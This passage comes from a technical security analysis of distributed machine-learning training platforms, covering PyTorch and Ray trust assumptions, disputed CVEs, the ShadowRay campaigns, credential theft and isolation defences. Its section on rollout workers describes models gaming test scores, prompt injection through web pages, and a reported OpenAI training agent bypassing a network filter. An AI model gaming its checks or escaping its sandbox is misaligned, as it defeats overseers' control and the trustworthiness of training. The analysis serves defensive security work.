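Most of the traffic afterwards consists of tensors, arrays of numbers such as gradients and weights. A communication library moves them, usually NCCL between GPUs and Gloo between CPUs. Processes can also send each other Python objects, or make a remote procedure call (RPC), which runs a function in another process. With default settings, the software checks very little at any stage.

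| Step | What identifies the other side | What protects the content |
|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous through an address | Knowing the address and port | Nothing |
| Rendezvous through a shared file | Permission to open the file | The disk's access rules |
| Joining the process group | The rank each process claims | Nothing |
| Exchanging tensors | Connection details from the rendezvous | Nothing |
| Exchanging objects or making remote calls | Connection details from the rendezvous | Nothing |

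A rank is only a label, so an outsider who reached the store before the real worker 3 could claim its rank, and the job might then start with the outsider in the group. An outsider who could write to the store might also replace a worker's address with another machine's and relay the traffic through that machine.

PyTorch has a debugging mode that checks whether all processes have called the same operation with tensors of the same shape. This helps engineers find programming errors, but it doesn't detect false gradients, because they have the same shape as real ones.

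AWS's *Collective communication initialization improvements* describes modified versions of NCCL and Gloo that can skip the connection to the TCPStore. The change is meant to speed up startup, but it also removes an entry point for attackers. The processes still have to get their connection details from another source, which the operator has to protect instead.

### What the frameworks' policies promise

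PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as distributed with version 2.6.0, states that the distributed features are for internal communication only and omit authorisation and encryption for performance reasons. They accept connections from any machine and "execute the workload sent without performing any checks". Anyone who can reach the network can therefore run code with the permissions of the user who started the job. The developers do not consider any of this a vulnerability.

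One exception to the statement about encryption is an optional Gloo transport that uses TLS, the protocol that protects websites. It appears in PyTorch's *GlooDeviceFactory.cpp*, part of the source code for the same version. If the software was built with TLS support, an operator can select this transport and supply a private key, a certificate and a list of trusted certificate authorities. On Linux, the default is plain TCP. The TLS option covers Gloo's connections but not NCCL, which carries most traffic between GPUs.

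Other frameworks make the same assumption. TensorFlow's developers warn about its distributed server in almost the same words as PyTorch's, again citing performance. They count a problem as a vulnerability only if it arises in a use they have described as safe, which excludes running this server on an untrusted network. Apache MXNet is an older framework with a built-in parameter-server design. Its *Reporting a security vulnerability* states that it has no security protections at all, and that an unauthenticated machine on the same network could crash the scheduler or a server by flooding it with data.

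All these policies put the trust boundary around the whole cluster. That fits the example platform when one firm runs it, but not when eight institutions each run a worker, because every push and pull then crosses a boundary.

### Reading and changing plaintext updates

An eavesdropper on one worker's network connection can copy the whole model, because the worker pulls both halves of it at every step. The eavesdropper also sees the worker's updates and may be able to reconstruct training examples from them. An all-reduce ring gives little extra protection. The connection carries both what the worker receives and what it sends, so the eavesdropper can recover the worker's complete gradient, as its two neighbours can if they conspire.

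An attacker who can alter messages has more influence. In the example with workers A, B and C, the gradients were −2, −6 and −1. If the attacker changes B's −6 to 3 on the way to the server, the average is 0 and the model does not change, even though B computed its gradient correctly and the server correctly averaged the values it received. Ordinary network checksums detect accidental damage but not this attack, because the attacker can recalculate them.

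Robust aggregation can contain this attack if it affects only one or two workers' connections. But an attacker on the connection to a parameter server could change all eight workers' updates, and the median and Krum both need a majority of honest updates.

### Why loading a Python object can run code

To send an object over a network, a program must first serialise it, which means turning it into a string of bytes. The receiver deserialises the bytes to rebuild the object. Python's standard serialisation method is pickle. When PyTorch processes exchange objects, the sender pickles the object and sends its size, then the bytes, and the receiver unpickles them.

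A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calling a named function with given arguments. Some objects need this because they cannot be restored from stored values alone. But whoever writes the pickle chooses the function, so a malicious sender can choose one that runs commands on the receiver's machine. Inspecting the rebuilt object does not protect the receiver, because the function has already run by then.

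Remote procedure calls are designed to run a function the sender has chosen. In PyTorch's RPC framework, a worker packs a function and its arguments into an object called a PythonUDF and sends it to the master, the process that started the distributed training. The master deserialises the object and calls the function. If nothing restricts which functions are allowed, a malicious worker can run arbitrary code on the master by naming one of Python's built-in functions for executing code.

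If the parameter servers on the example platform accept unrestricted remote calls, an intruder on one worker can take over both servers and gain full control of the model. MXNet's servers have a similar weakness, because a worker can send a custom optimizer as a pickle file and the server runs the code it contains without checking it.

Developers can restrict what an unpickler may do. PyTorch, for example, has a mode for loading saved weights that is meant to accept only harmless contents. PyTorch's 2.6.0 policy described this mode as secure to the developers' knowledge, but with a significantly larger attack surface than safetensors, a more limited file format. Two flaws reported since 2025 show that the restriction does not stop every attack. In comments on a bug report opened by Hanwate (2025), Alexander Lent explained that the mode still loaded files in an old archive format unsafely.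 OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes a later flaw, fixed in version 2.10.0, that let a malicious checkpoint corrupt memory and potentially run code.

Both flaws concern files, but a server that unpickles network messages relies on the same kind of filter. A safer design avoids pickle in ordinary traffic, because a parameter server needs to receive only arrays of numbers and a few fixed commands, such as "push" and "pull". A compromised worker could still send false numbers, but it could not choose which function the server runs.

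### Three disputed vulnerability reports

Researchers have reported this behaviour as a vulnerability at least three times. Each report received a number in CVE, the public list of known software flaws, and a severity score out of 10.

| Report | Part of PyTorch | Published | Highest score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-5480 | RPC framework | 6 June 2024 | 10 | Rejected on 2 October 2024 |
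| CVE-2024-48063 | RemoteModule | 29 October 2024 | 9.8 | Still listed, marked as disputed |
| CVE-2024-7804 | Deserialisation in the RPC framework | 20 March 2025 | 9.8 | Rejected on 1 April 2025 |

The first report came through Huntr, which pays people who find flaws in AI software. The researcher received $1,500, according to Arghire's *Critical PyTorch Vulnerability Can Lead to Sensitive AI Data Theft*. Huntr said a worker could take over the master because the master did not restrict which functions it ran. heise online's *Vulnerability in PyTorch allows command injection via RPC on the master node* reported that Germany's CERT-Bund, a government computer emergency team, also issued a warning with the highest score. Huntr withdrew the entry four months after publication, according to the change history in NVD's *CVE-2024-5480* (2024).

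CVE-2024-7804 described almost the same problem and lasted only twelve days, according to the history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025). GitHub withdrew its own advisory because the report described "known functionality of PyTorch", a reason given in both GitLab's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) and Red Hat's *CVE-2024-7804*. In May 2026, GitLab's page still showed the original score of 9.8 and a note that no solution was available.

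CVE-2024-48063 concerns RemoteModule, a feature that places part of a model on another machine. MITRE's *CVE-2024-48063* (2024) keeps the entry published but notes that several parties dispute it because the behaviour is intended. OSV's *CVE-2024-48063* (2024) still carried that note after an August 2026 update. Vulnerability databases differ on whether the problem has been fixed. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) gives 2.5.0 as the fixed version, while Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* lists 2.6.0 as vulnerable. The 2.5.0 entry may only reflect that the original report covered versions up to 2.4.1. An operator should not assume that upgrading makes RemoteModule safe on an untrusted network.

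This is arguably a vulnerability because a worker's job is to compute updates, and most operators would not expect an intruder who breaks into one worker to gain control of the master. The attack needs no password, and the software gives the master no way to refuse a dangerous function.

The case against is that the feature is meant to run functions on other machines, and that PyTorch's policy warns against using it on untrusted networks. Blocking a few dangerous functions would probably not help much, since an attacker could combine others, and blocking all of them would remove the feature. The policy also came up on PyTorch's developer forum, in the thread *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*. A user asked about a warning for CVE-2024-5480 from Black Duck, a security scanner, which remained after they upgraded PyTorch from version 2.2.2 to 2.4.1. Those who replied pointed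 to the policy and said that the distributed features should be used only in a trusted environment. The user passed this on to the team running the scanner, and the team removed the flag.

That outcome makes sense for someone who only runs pretrained models, as this user did. It is less helpful for eight institutions training together, because their scanners may now give no warning about a feature that lets any of them take over the coordinator's machine. On such a platform, the open RPC interface is a vulnerability whether or not PyTorch contains a bug. Even a single firm has reason to treat it as one if it wants to confine an intruder to one worker. The same dispute has arisen over the job interface of Ray, another framework for distributed Python programs.

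### A private address that did not keep the store private

The developers' position depends on operators being able to keep the network private. An advisory about vLLM, a program that serves language models to users, shows how this can fail. Operators could give vLLM a private IP address for a channel between its machines, and would reasonably expect it to accept connections only at that address. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025), PyTorch's TCPStore listened on all of the machine's network interfaces, and PyTorch used the given address only for outgoing connections to the store. If the machine also had a public interface, the store could be reachable from the internet.

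PyTorch's developers intentionally don't restrict the TCPStore to the chosen network interface, so vLLM's developers added a workaround in version 0.8.5 that does. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* rates the flaw as moderate, partly because Red Hat's products put vLLM machines on an isolated network by default. In vLLM, the flaw affected only one way of transferring data between machines, but any training job that uses the TCPStore can have the same problem.

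vLLM's *Security* therefore recommends a firewall that blocks every incoming connection except those to the public interface of the service, with internal ports open only to trusted machines. It also warns that PyTorch may open such a port even when vLLM runs on a single machine. For the example platform, the equivalent would be a rule that admits only the scheduler, the eight workers and the two servers to the internal ports. A firewall outside the machines is also useful because it still works if a program listens on the wrong interface.

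### Networks that bypass the operating system

Fast clusters often use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes two common versions. InfiniBand uses a dedicated network, while RoCE v2 carries RDMA messages inside ordinary internet packets, which routers can forward between networks. Engineers, or eavesdroppers with access to RoCE v2 traffic, can inspect it with standard tools.

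RDMA is fast partly because it skips the operating system, but *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) points out that this also skips the operating system's access controls. In a one-sided write, the sender's network card puts data directly into the receiver's memory, and no program on the receiving machine has to approve it. An attacker who could forge such a write might change a gradient after it had arrived intact.

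The protocol's checks protect better against misdirected packets than against a deliberate attacker. A sender must supply a key for the region of memory it wants to use, and packets carry sequence numbers. But RoCE v2 does not encrypt packet headers or contents, so someone watching the network can read the keys and sequence numbers. *RoCE BALBOA* cites earlier research in which attackers easily took over existing RDMA connections.

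Researchers have proposed several ways to close this gap. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) compares two of them with its own method. Bedrock uses programmable switches to check where RDMA messages come from and what they may access. sRDMA extends the RDMA protocol so that machines authenticate and encrypt their messages. The paper's system separates customers on Slingshot, a supercomputer network, by assigning their programs to virtual networks. It works with Kubernetes, which many clusters use to run programs in isolated containers.

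Virtual networks and checks in the switch can keep other customers from reaching the job, but anyone who controls the switch or taps a cable can still read the traffic. sRDMA also protects against these attackers, who would need the encryption keys to read it.

### Network isolation, mutual TLS and encrypted links

Every framework recommends isolation, which requires no changes to the training program and does not slow down traffic. However, it offers no protection from an intruder who is already inside, and a single wrong setting can remove it. It also depends on the switches, because an intruder who controlled one might be able to change the rules that keep the network isolated. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA fixed several flaws in its switch software that month, including a privilege-escalation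 flaw in Cumulus Linux and another that could let an attacker run code.

Mutual TLS instead makes each node prove its identity by presenting a certificate and showing that it holds the matching private key. When a browser visits a website, normally only the site does this. The two nodes then agree on a temporary key, which they use to encrypt messages and detect changes to them. The example platform has 16 connections between workers and servers but would need only ten certificates, one for each node. With 100 workers and 10 servers, there would be 1,000 connections and 110 certificates.

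The software also has to check that each worker's certificate matches its rank. Otherwise, worker 3 could use its own valid certificate to present itself as worker 5. Even then, mutual TLS does not detect a compromised worker, so it would not have prevented the attack in CVE-2024-5480 if the malicious worker had a valid certificate. Preventing that attack requires restricting what the master will run.

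TLS is difficult to combine with RDMA because software normally performs the encryption, and RDMA is designed to bypass that software. A job could use ordinary TCP connections instead, but they are slower even without encryption. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) reports 37.2 gigabits per second with RDMA and 21.6 with TCP on the same 40-gigabit network card. The delay was 0.74 microseconds with RDMA and 8.95 with TCP.

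The effect on training depends on how much of each step the machines spend communicating. If communication takes a share $c$ of the step and throughput falls to a fraction $r$ of its former value, the step takes

$$1 + c\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)$$

times as long. Moving from RDMA to TCP gives $r \approx 0.58$. With the 22% to 47% communication shares that Song and colleagues cite for two older models, each step would take about 16% to 34% longer. The real slowdown could be smaller if the workers compute while they communicate, or larger on newer clusters with much faster links.

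Bångsbo and colleagues also tried to encrypt RDMA traffic inside a programmable switch instead of on the computers. They reached at most 1.9 gigabits per second, about a twentieth of the unencrypted RDMA speed, although the tests used different packet sizes. The switch had no encryption hardware and sent each packet through its pipeline ten times for every 16 bytes of payload. A 128-byte payload needed 80 passes, and a 4,096-byte payload would need 2,560. With 256-byte payloads, the switch lost 18% of the packets even at very low speed.

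The protection was also limited. The switch used a mode of the AES cipher that encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so patterns remain visible. The design did not address altered or replayed packets, and the data travelled unencrypted from the sending computer to the switch. The researchers call the system viable for production use, but it is too slow for training traffic and leaves the updates open to tampering.

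Network cards with built-in encryption are more promising. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the example of PSP, a protocol from Google that lets the card encrypt RDMA traffic without using the processor. Bångsbo and colleagues object that such cards are expensive and tie the buyer to one manufacturer. That matters for a small cluster, but an operator who already buys high-end cards may be able to turn encryption on. If encryption reduced throughput by 5%, each step would take only about 1% to 2.5% longer, by the formula above.

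An operator can protect different kinds of traffic differently. Authenticating and encrypting rendezvous messages and remote calls should add little overhead, because they are small compared with gradients, and it protects the messages an outsider could use to join the job or run code. A single firm could reasonably leave the gradients themselves unencrypted on an isolated network. On rented machines or between institutions, the gradients need encryption too, which means either encrypting them in the network card or accepting a slower connection.

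Something also has to distribute the private keys. The scheduler is the obvious choice because it starts the workers and servers, but an intruder who controls it could copy any worker's key and impersonate that worker.

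## Scheduler, dashboard and shared hosts

The control plane consists of the scheduler, the web dashboard that displays its jobs, and the interface through which users submit them. An intruder on the example platform's scheduler could copy keys, but could also do more serious harm, because the scheduler sends all ten workers and servers the code they run.

Anyone who can submit a job can run code on every node. An attacker with this access doesn't need a software bug, because the scheduler is designed to run submitted code. Of the platform's 53 flows, 52 start or end on a machine that runs the submitted code, and the other is the submission itself. An intruder on one worker can reach only six of these flows. Robust aggregation doesn't protect against a malicious job, because the job includes the aggregation rule.

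### What Ray assumes about its network

Ray, an open-source framework that runs Python programs across a cluster, is the best-documented example of an open control plane. Its developer, Anyscale, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI as users, according to The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say*.

Users can submit work to a Ray cluster through its dashboard, its job interface or a client program on their own computer. Ray's *Security* page warns that anyone who can reach the network ports of these services can run any code on the cluster. Ray's developers leave protection to the operator, who must put the cluster on a controlled network and run only trusted code on it. Ray does not isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other or restrict what each developer can do. Teams that need isolation must use separate clusters.

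Suppose the bank's fraud and marketing teams share one Ray cluster. Ray would not stop a marketing analyst's job from interfering with the fraud model's training. The bank could run two clusters, but it would lose some of the savings from sharing machines.

### CVE-2023-48022 and the ShadowRay campaigns

CVE-2023-48022 allows an attacker who can reach Ray's job interface to run code without a password. The security site BeyondMachines rates its severity 9.8 out of 10, but Anyscale disputed that it was a flaw. In March 2024, Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) noted that Ray 2.8.1 addressed four related bugs but that Anyscale did not plan to address this one.

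Attackers were already using it in a campaign that the security company Oligo reported in March 2024 and named ShadowRay. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) traces the attacks back to late 2023 and describes them as the first known real-world campaign against AI workloads. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on other people's clusters and stole passwords and data from running jobs.

In November 2025, Oligo discovered a second campaign, run by a different group, that may have started in September 2024. The attackers submitted jobs to exposed dashboards and used Ray's scheduling functions to place their software on every live node. They used only about 60% of the processors so that the owners would be less likely to notice. When a job failed, they read the error message in the dashboard's job history and used it to correct their next attempt.

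On one machine, the mining program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use. An operator therefore needs a measurement that doesn't come from Ray, such as the machines' power draw. Lumelsky and Elbaz say an A100, a common data-centre GPU, rents for $3 to $4 an hour, so eight stolen GPUs would cost their owner about $4,000 to $5,400 a week.

The infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from an account on GitLab, a site for sharing code. GitLab removed the account on 5 November, but within days the group had moved to GitHub. Removing the account did not close the job interfaces the group had used to get in.

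The dispute over the CVE made the flaw harder to manage in practice, because most vulnerability management consists of comparing installed versions with fixed ones, and this CVE has no fixed version. Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* nevertheless states that Ray 2.4.0 fixed the flaw. An operator who relied on that and upgraded to 2.4.0 would have been as exposed as before.

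Anyscale argues that Ray is safe on the kind of network its documentation requires. This largely holds for these two campaigns, which spread through dashboards that strangers could reach. But the campaigns also showed that many operators did not follow the documentation, so its warnings did not protect them.

### How many servers the attackers took over

Nobody has published a reliable count of compromised servers for the second campaign. Lumelsky and Elbaz report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, and elsewhere in the same article over 200,000. They write that "a portion" of these were vulnerable or already compromised, and that some were honeypots, decoys set up by researchers to attract attackers. Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* treats the exposed servers as compromised, describing a campaign that exploits the flaw to take over more than 200,000 of them.

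Oligo's maps and charts use data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Shodan's scans can show that a machine responds like a Ray dashboard but not whether anyone has submitted a malicious job there, so the data does not support Hive Pro's version.

The much lower figure of 5,000 is even less well supported. Daily Security Review gives it as the number of infected machines in its summary but as the number of publicly accessible ones in the text below, and doesn't name the scanner or the date. The figure may be old, since it is close to the "few thousand" exposed servers that Oligo saw during the first campaign.

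Even the growth in exposure is uncertain. An increase from a few thousand servers to 230,000 would be far more than tenfold, but Oligo calls it tenfold in a caption in its article, which implies a starting figure of about 20,000. It is reasonable to conclude that more than 200,000 machines looked like open Ray dashboards in November 2025, and that attackers controlled an unknown share of them.

### A browser as the bridge into a private network

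A later flaw, CVE-2025-62593, could affect operators who had kept Ray off the internet. Suppose an engineer at the bank runs Ray on a laptop and sets Ray to accept connections only from that laptop. The engineer's browser is on the same laptop, and it runs code from the websites the engineer visits.

*CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) describes two barriers that should have kept that code away from Ray. The first was a check in Ray that rejected any request whose User-Agent header, which identifies the sending program, began with "Mozilla", as browsers' headers do. But Firefox and Safari allow a web page's code to change this header. The second was the browser's same-origin policy, which restricts what a page from one site can do with another.

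Attackers can get around this policy with DNS rebinding. DNS translates website names into network addresses, and attackers control the translation for their own sites. After the engineer's browser loads a malicious page, the attackers change the translation so that the site's name points to the engineer's own machine. Because the name is the same, the browser treats Ray as part of the malicious site, and the page can submit a job. The attack only requires the engineer to visit the site or see a malicious advertisement.

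Saglam, writing for Anyscale, presents this mainly as a danger to developers' own machines. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) adds that the browser can also relay the attack to Ray clusters elsewhere in a private company network. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy, because an outsider tricks it into misusing its legitimate access. If the bank's firewall admits only its engineers' laptops to the scheduler, it will also admit the malicious request, because it comes from one of those laptops.

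Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025 by properly checking which site a browser's request comes from. On 17 August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. US federal agencies had three days to act, as SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* also reported. The listing is good evidence that somebody had attacked unpatched systems, but it does not show how many.

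### Token authentication

Ray 2.52.0 also introduced the framework's first built-in check on who is submitting work. The operator creates a secret called a token and copies it to every node and every user's machine. Each request must include the token, and the receiving service compares it with its own copy. This check would have stopped strangers from submitting jobs in the ShadowRay campaigns. It is also a second defence against the browser attack, because a malicious page cannot read or guess the token.

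At first, the protection was off unless the operator turned it on. VulnCheck published an advisory about that default with a severity of 9.3, and Miggo lists it as CVE-2025-34351. The version that fixed one serious flaw thus received a CVE of its own. The default has since changed in stages, as Ray's guide to the feature describes:

| Ray version | Token authentication |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Not available |
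| 2.52.0 (November 2025) | Available, off by default |
| 2.59 (October 2026) | On by default for local clusters, with one exception |
| 2.61 | On by default for every cluster |

The exception is a cluster that a user starts from the command line before any token exists. Ray 2.59 starts such a cluster without authentication and prints a warning. From 2.61, according to Ray's guide for that version, Ray will not start the cluster until the user creates a token or explicitly turns authentication off.

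A training platform runs on many machines, so it gets the protection by default only from version 2.61. PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, lists 2.60.1, which still leaves the choice to the operator of a remote cluster. Many users are on older versions. According to pepy.tech's *ray* page, 2.56.1 and 2.55.1 were the most downloaded versions last quarter, with about 14% and 10% of downloads. Both contain the fix for the browser attack but leave authentication off. Download counts include automated tests, so they are only a rough guide to what clusters run.

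Token authentication has several weaknesses even when it is enabled. All users share one token, so it does not identify which engineer submitted a job, and the bank cannot exclude one former employee without replacing the token everywhere. The token never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, so an eavesdropper can copy it from a single request. Ray also stores it as plain text in a file on each machine, where any job running under the same user account could read it.

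Some parts of a system may lack the token check. Ray's *Token Authentication*, a guide for Ray developers, explains that most internal services apply the check automatically, but that developers must add it by hand to each new web service. If they omitted it from one, that service would accept requests without a token, even though the cluster's operator may believe that every request needs one.

An operator can fill some of these gaps with a proxy, a server in front of the dashboard that makes each person log in with their own account. The proxy can record who submitted what and deny access to people who have left. It can also store the token so that users never hold a copy. It does not isolate running jobs from one another.

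### Images and libraries that every node runs

Nodes usually run their software in containers. A container packages a program with its libraries and separates it from other programs on the machine, although they all share the same operating-system kernel. The operator typically builds one container image and starts every worker from it, so a malicious library in that image runs on all eight workers. The container's isolation doesn't protect the worker from the library, because the library runs inside the container.

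PyTorch's maintainers reported a supply-chain attack in December 2022. For five days, people who installed the test version of PyTorch on Linux with the standard installer also received a malicious package from PyPI. The package had the same name as one of PyTorch's own components, and the installer downloaded it instead. It copied files from the machine, including login keys for other computers.

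Operators can reduce this risk by pinning each library, which means naming its exact version and checking its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Pinning keeps out a malicious new release, but it preserves old flaws. Saglam advises Ray users to look for outdated copies in lists of pinned versions, base images, test machines and long-lived notebook environments. The bank therefore has to combine pinning with regular, deliberate upgrades.

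Permission to replace the shared image deserves the same protection as permission to submit jobs, because anyone who can replace the image decides what every node runs the next time it loads it. The bank can sign its images and have the nodes reject any without a valid signature. This stops an intruder who breaks into the image store from getting nodes to run a tampered image, but not one who breaks into the system that builds and signs the images.

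### Credentials

Passwords and access keys let an attacker move from one node to everything the node can reach. In the second ShadowRay campaign, the attackers searched clusters for keys to Amazon's cloud. A group called TeamPCP went further in December 2025, The Hacker News reported, citing findings by the security company Flare. Its software looked for exposed Ray dashboards and for open interfaces to Docker and Kubernetes, two programs that run and manage containers. Inside a Kubernetes cluster, it collected credentials and then placed a container with access to the host's files on every node, which gave the attackers control of the machines as well as the jobs on them.

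On the example platform, giving each worker a key to only its own eighth of the data limits what an intruder can read. But if the key is permanent, an intruder who copied it could keep reading that data from elsewhere long after the job ended. The scheduler could instead issue keys that expire after an hour. A copied key would then stop working within the hour, although an intruder still on the worker could read each replacement.

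Jobs often receive their keys through environment variables, which other code in the same process can read. Ray's developers therefore recommend keeping the token in a file, but this does not help if a snooping library can read the file too.

### Dataset and checkpoint stores

In July 2026, attackers used ENCFORGE, ransomware built for machine-learning files. It looks for about 180 file types, including checkpoints and training datasets, according to Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure*. Researchers at the security company Sysdig found it on a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. They attribute the attack to an operator they call JadePuffer, who used an AI agent to carry it out. The agent collected cloud keys and database passwords from the server, used them to reach internal systems, and deployed the ransomware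 on its second attempt.

This was not an attack on a training cluster, and Help Net Security names no organisation that lost a model to it. But the choice of file types shows that criminals expect model owners to pay. Sysdig, which sells protection against such attacks, estimates that rebuilding a model costs $75,000 to $500,000. The largest models would cost far more.

The loss depends mainly on the age of the newest copy the attackers cannot reach. If $N$ GPUs cost $c$ dollars an hour each and the last safe copy is $h$ hours old, repeating the lost work costs

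$$N \times h \times c$$

At the A100 prices above, restoring from a day-old copy would cost $576 to $768 for the example platform's eight workers and about $74,000 to $98,000 for a job on 1,024 GPUs. These sums cover only computing time and assume that the training data survive.

Ordinary permissions can prevent much of this damage. The workers only need to read the dataset, and the parameter servers need to add checkpoints but not overwrite or delete old ones. If the stores enforce these limits, ransomware inside a job cannot destroy the dataset or existing checkpoints. It still could with an administrator's cloud key, so Sysdig also recommends offline copies.

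An attacker who edits a checkpoint is harder to notice than one who encrypts it, and can plant a backdoor that all the workers load after the next interruption. To detect such edits, each server could hash every checkpoint it writes and store the hash where jobs cannot alter it, and the platform could compare hashes before loading. The comparison would not detect weights that a malicious server changed before saving them. Similarly, a hash of the dataset would reveal later changes but not false records that were there from the beginning.

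### GPUs shared between tenants

On rented machines, the bank may share a host with the provider's other customers, called tenants. If the provider separates tenants only with containers, one flaw in the shared software can let a tenant escape its container. GPUs add to that software because a container can use a GPU only after a highly privileged program on the host connects it to the GPU's drivers.

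In 2025, NVIDIA fixed two serious container escape vulnerabilities in its Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. The first, CVE-2025-23359, fixed in February, bypassed the fix for a similar flaw from 2024. The second, CVE-2025-23266, fixed in July, was discovered by the cloud security company Wiz, which named it NVIDIAScape. This second flaw let a malicious image make one of the toolkit's privileged set-up programs run the attacker's code on the host, where it could reach the data and models of every other tenant. Many GPU services let customers supply their own images, so an ordinary customer could carry out the attack.

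Some tenants share a GPU as well as a host. With time-slicing, they take turns on the whole chip, and the hardware does not separate their memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature separates tenants better by dividing some of the company's data-centre chips into parts with their own memory and processing units.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated one risk of sharing a GPU. On an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, they accessed some memory cells so intensively that bits in neighbouring cells flipped. Flipping a single bit in the right place ruined another user's image classifier. Error-correcting memory blocked the attack but slowed the GPU somewhat, and many data-centre GPUs have it on by default. The experiment matters most for cheaper shared machines where the owner has turned error correction off.

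A tenant can isolate itself from other tenants by renting whole machines, or at least a virtual machine with its own kernel and GPUs. Some of that hardware sits idle whenever the job does not need all of it. Neither option protects the tenant from the provider, a problem that confidential computing addresses.

### Rollout workers that run the model's own code

In the cases described so far, people wrote all the code on the platform, whether they were honest or malicious. With reinforcement learning, the model being trained may also write code that runs on the cluster. The model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task, and machines called rollout workers run the current model to produce those attempts. If the task is to write a program, the platform usually has to run the program to score it.

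Such code can be harmful without an outside attacker. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, and a program that tampers with the test may score higher than one that solves the problem. An outsider can also influence the code by hiding instructions in a task or in a web page that the model reads during an attempt.

Training runs execute so many programs that rare behaviour becomes likely. A run with 500 steps, 1,000 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task executes 8 million programs, too many to review by hand. If one program in a million tried to reach another machine, the run would include about eight such programs.

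Running untrusted programs on rollout workers breaks Ray's condition that operators run only trusted code. Saglam points out that every host inside the cluster's network boundary is in effect authorised to submit work to the cluster. Without token authentication, a program on a rollout worker could therefore submit its own job and reach every node. With authentication on, the program could still do this if it found the token file.

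In one reported case, OpenAI said that an agent in one of its training runs bypassed a network filter on 20 September 2026 and queried an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

A safer design runs each program in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the platform deletes afterwards. A small virtual machine isolates the program better than a container, because containers share the host's kernel. The sandbox should contain no keys and have no route to the scheduler, the stores or the other workers. Blocking internet access as well is simple for programming exercises, but it rules out tasks that require the model to search the web or install software.

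The scoring program belongs outside the sandbox. If it runs inside it with the model's code, that code can change the result, and the worker then computes a correct gradient from a false score. The update would look normal to the parameter servers, as it does when an attacker poisons the data, but this can happen without an attacker entering the platform.

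## Nodes that each hold part of the model

Most of the attacks on training described so far assume data parallelism. Under model parallelism, each worker needs the others' results to do its own work. Dang and colleagues warn that these extra dependencies let faults spread more easily.

### One training step in three stages

Suppose three workers form a pipeline. Each stage holds one weight and multiplies whatever it receives by that weight. The weights are 1, 2 and 1, the training example has input 2 and target 5, and the loss is half the squared error. One step goes like this:

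1. Stage 1 multiplies the input by 1 and sends the activation 2 forward.
2. Stage 2 multiplies this by 2 and sends 4 forward.
3. Stage 3 multiplies this by 1 and predicts 4. The loss changes with the prediction at a rate of 4 − 5 = −1.
4. Stage 3 multiplies −1 by the activation it received, 4, which gives a gradient of −4 for its own weight. It also multiplies −1 by its weight and sends the result, −1, back to stage 2.
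5. Stage 2 calculates a gradient of −1 × 2 = −2 for its own weight and sends −1 × 2 = −2 back to stage 1.
6. Stage 1 calculates a gradient of −2 × 2 = −4 for its own weight.

Each stage then updates its own weight. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights become 1.04, 2.02 and 1.04, and the prediction rises from 4 to about 4.37.

| Stage | What it sees, besides its own weights | What it can alter, besides its own weights |
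|---|---|---|
| First | Training inputs and the gradients from stage 2 | Activations sent forward |
| Middle | Activations from stage 1 and gradients from stage 3 | Activations sent forward and gradients sent back |
| Last | Activations from stage 2, targets and predictions | Gradients sent back |

The last stage has the most control over what the model learns, because it calculates the loss. An intruder there could replace the target 5 with any other number, and the earlier stages would train towards that number. Unlike an intruder on a data-parallel worker, an intruder on one stage cannot copy the whole model.

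### Why averaging offers no protection

Suppose stage 2 reverses the sign of its output and sends −4, while stages 1 and 3 are honest and do their arithmetic correctly. Stage 3 predicts −4, an error of −9, and calculates a gradient of 36 for its weight, which falls to 0.64 instead of rising to 1.04. If stage 2 otherwise follows the procedure, it sends −18 back, and stage 1's weight jumps to 1.36.

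A parameter server can compare one worker's gradient with the others', but when each node holds a different stage of the model, no other node calculates the same output. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a lack of comparable values. Even a stage that receives only zeros cannot tell whether the previous stage has tampered with its output. Averaging the outputs of different stages would not help, because they come from different layers.

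Operators of large jobs usually run several copies of the pipeline in parallel. The workers that hold the same stage combine their weight gradients, and they can use a robust rule such as the median. Their activations differ, however, because each copy processes different examples. A worker that tampers with activations also corrupts the gradients of every other stage in its pipeline. In a grid of eight pipelines with 16 stages each, four malicious workers in different pipelines, only 3% of the 128 workers, could therefore corrupt half of the gradients at every stage and leave the median without an honest majority. With eight data-parallel workers and no pipelines, the attacker would need to control half of the workers.

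### How much harm one stage can do

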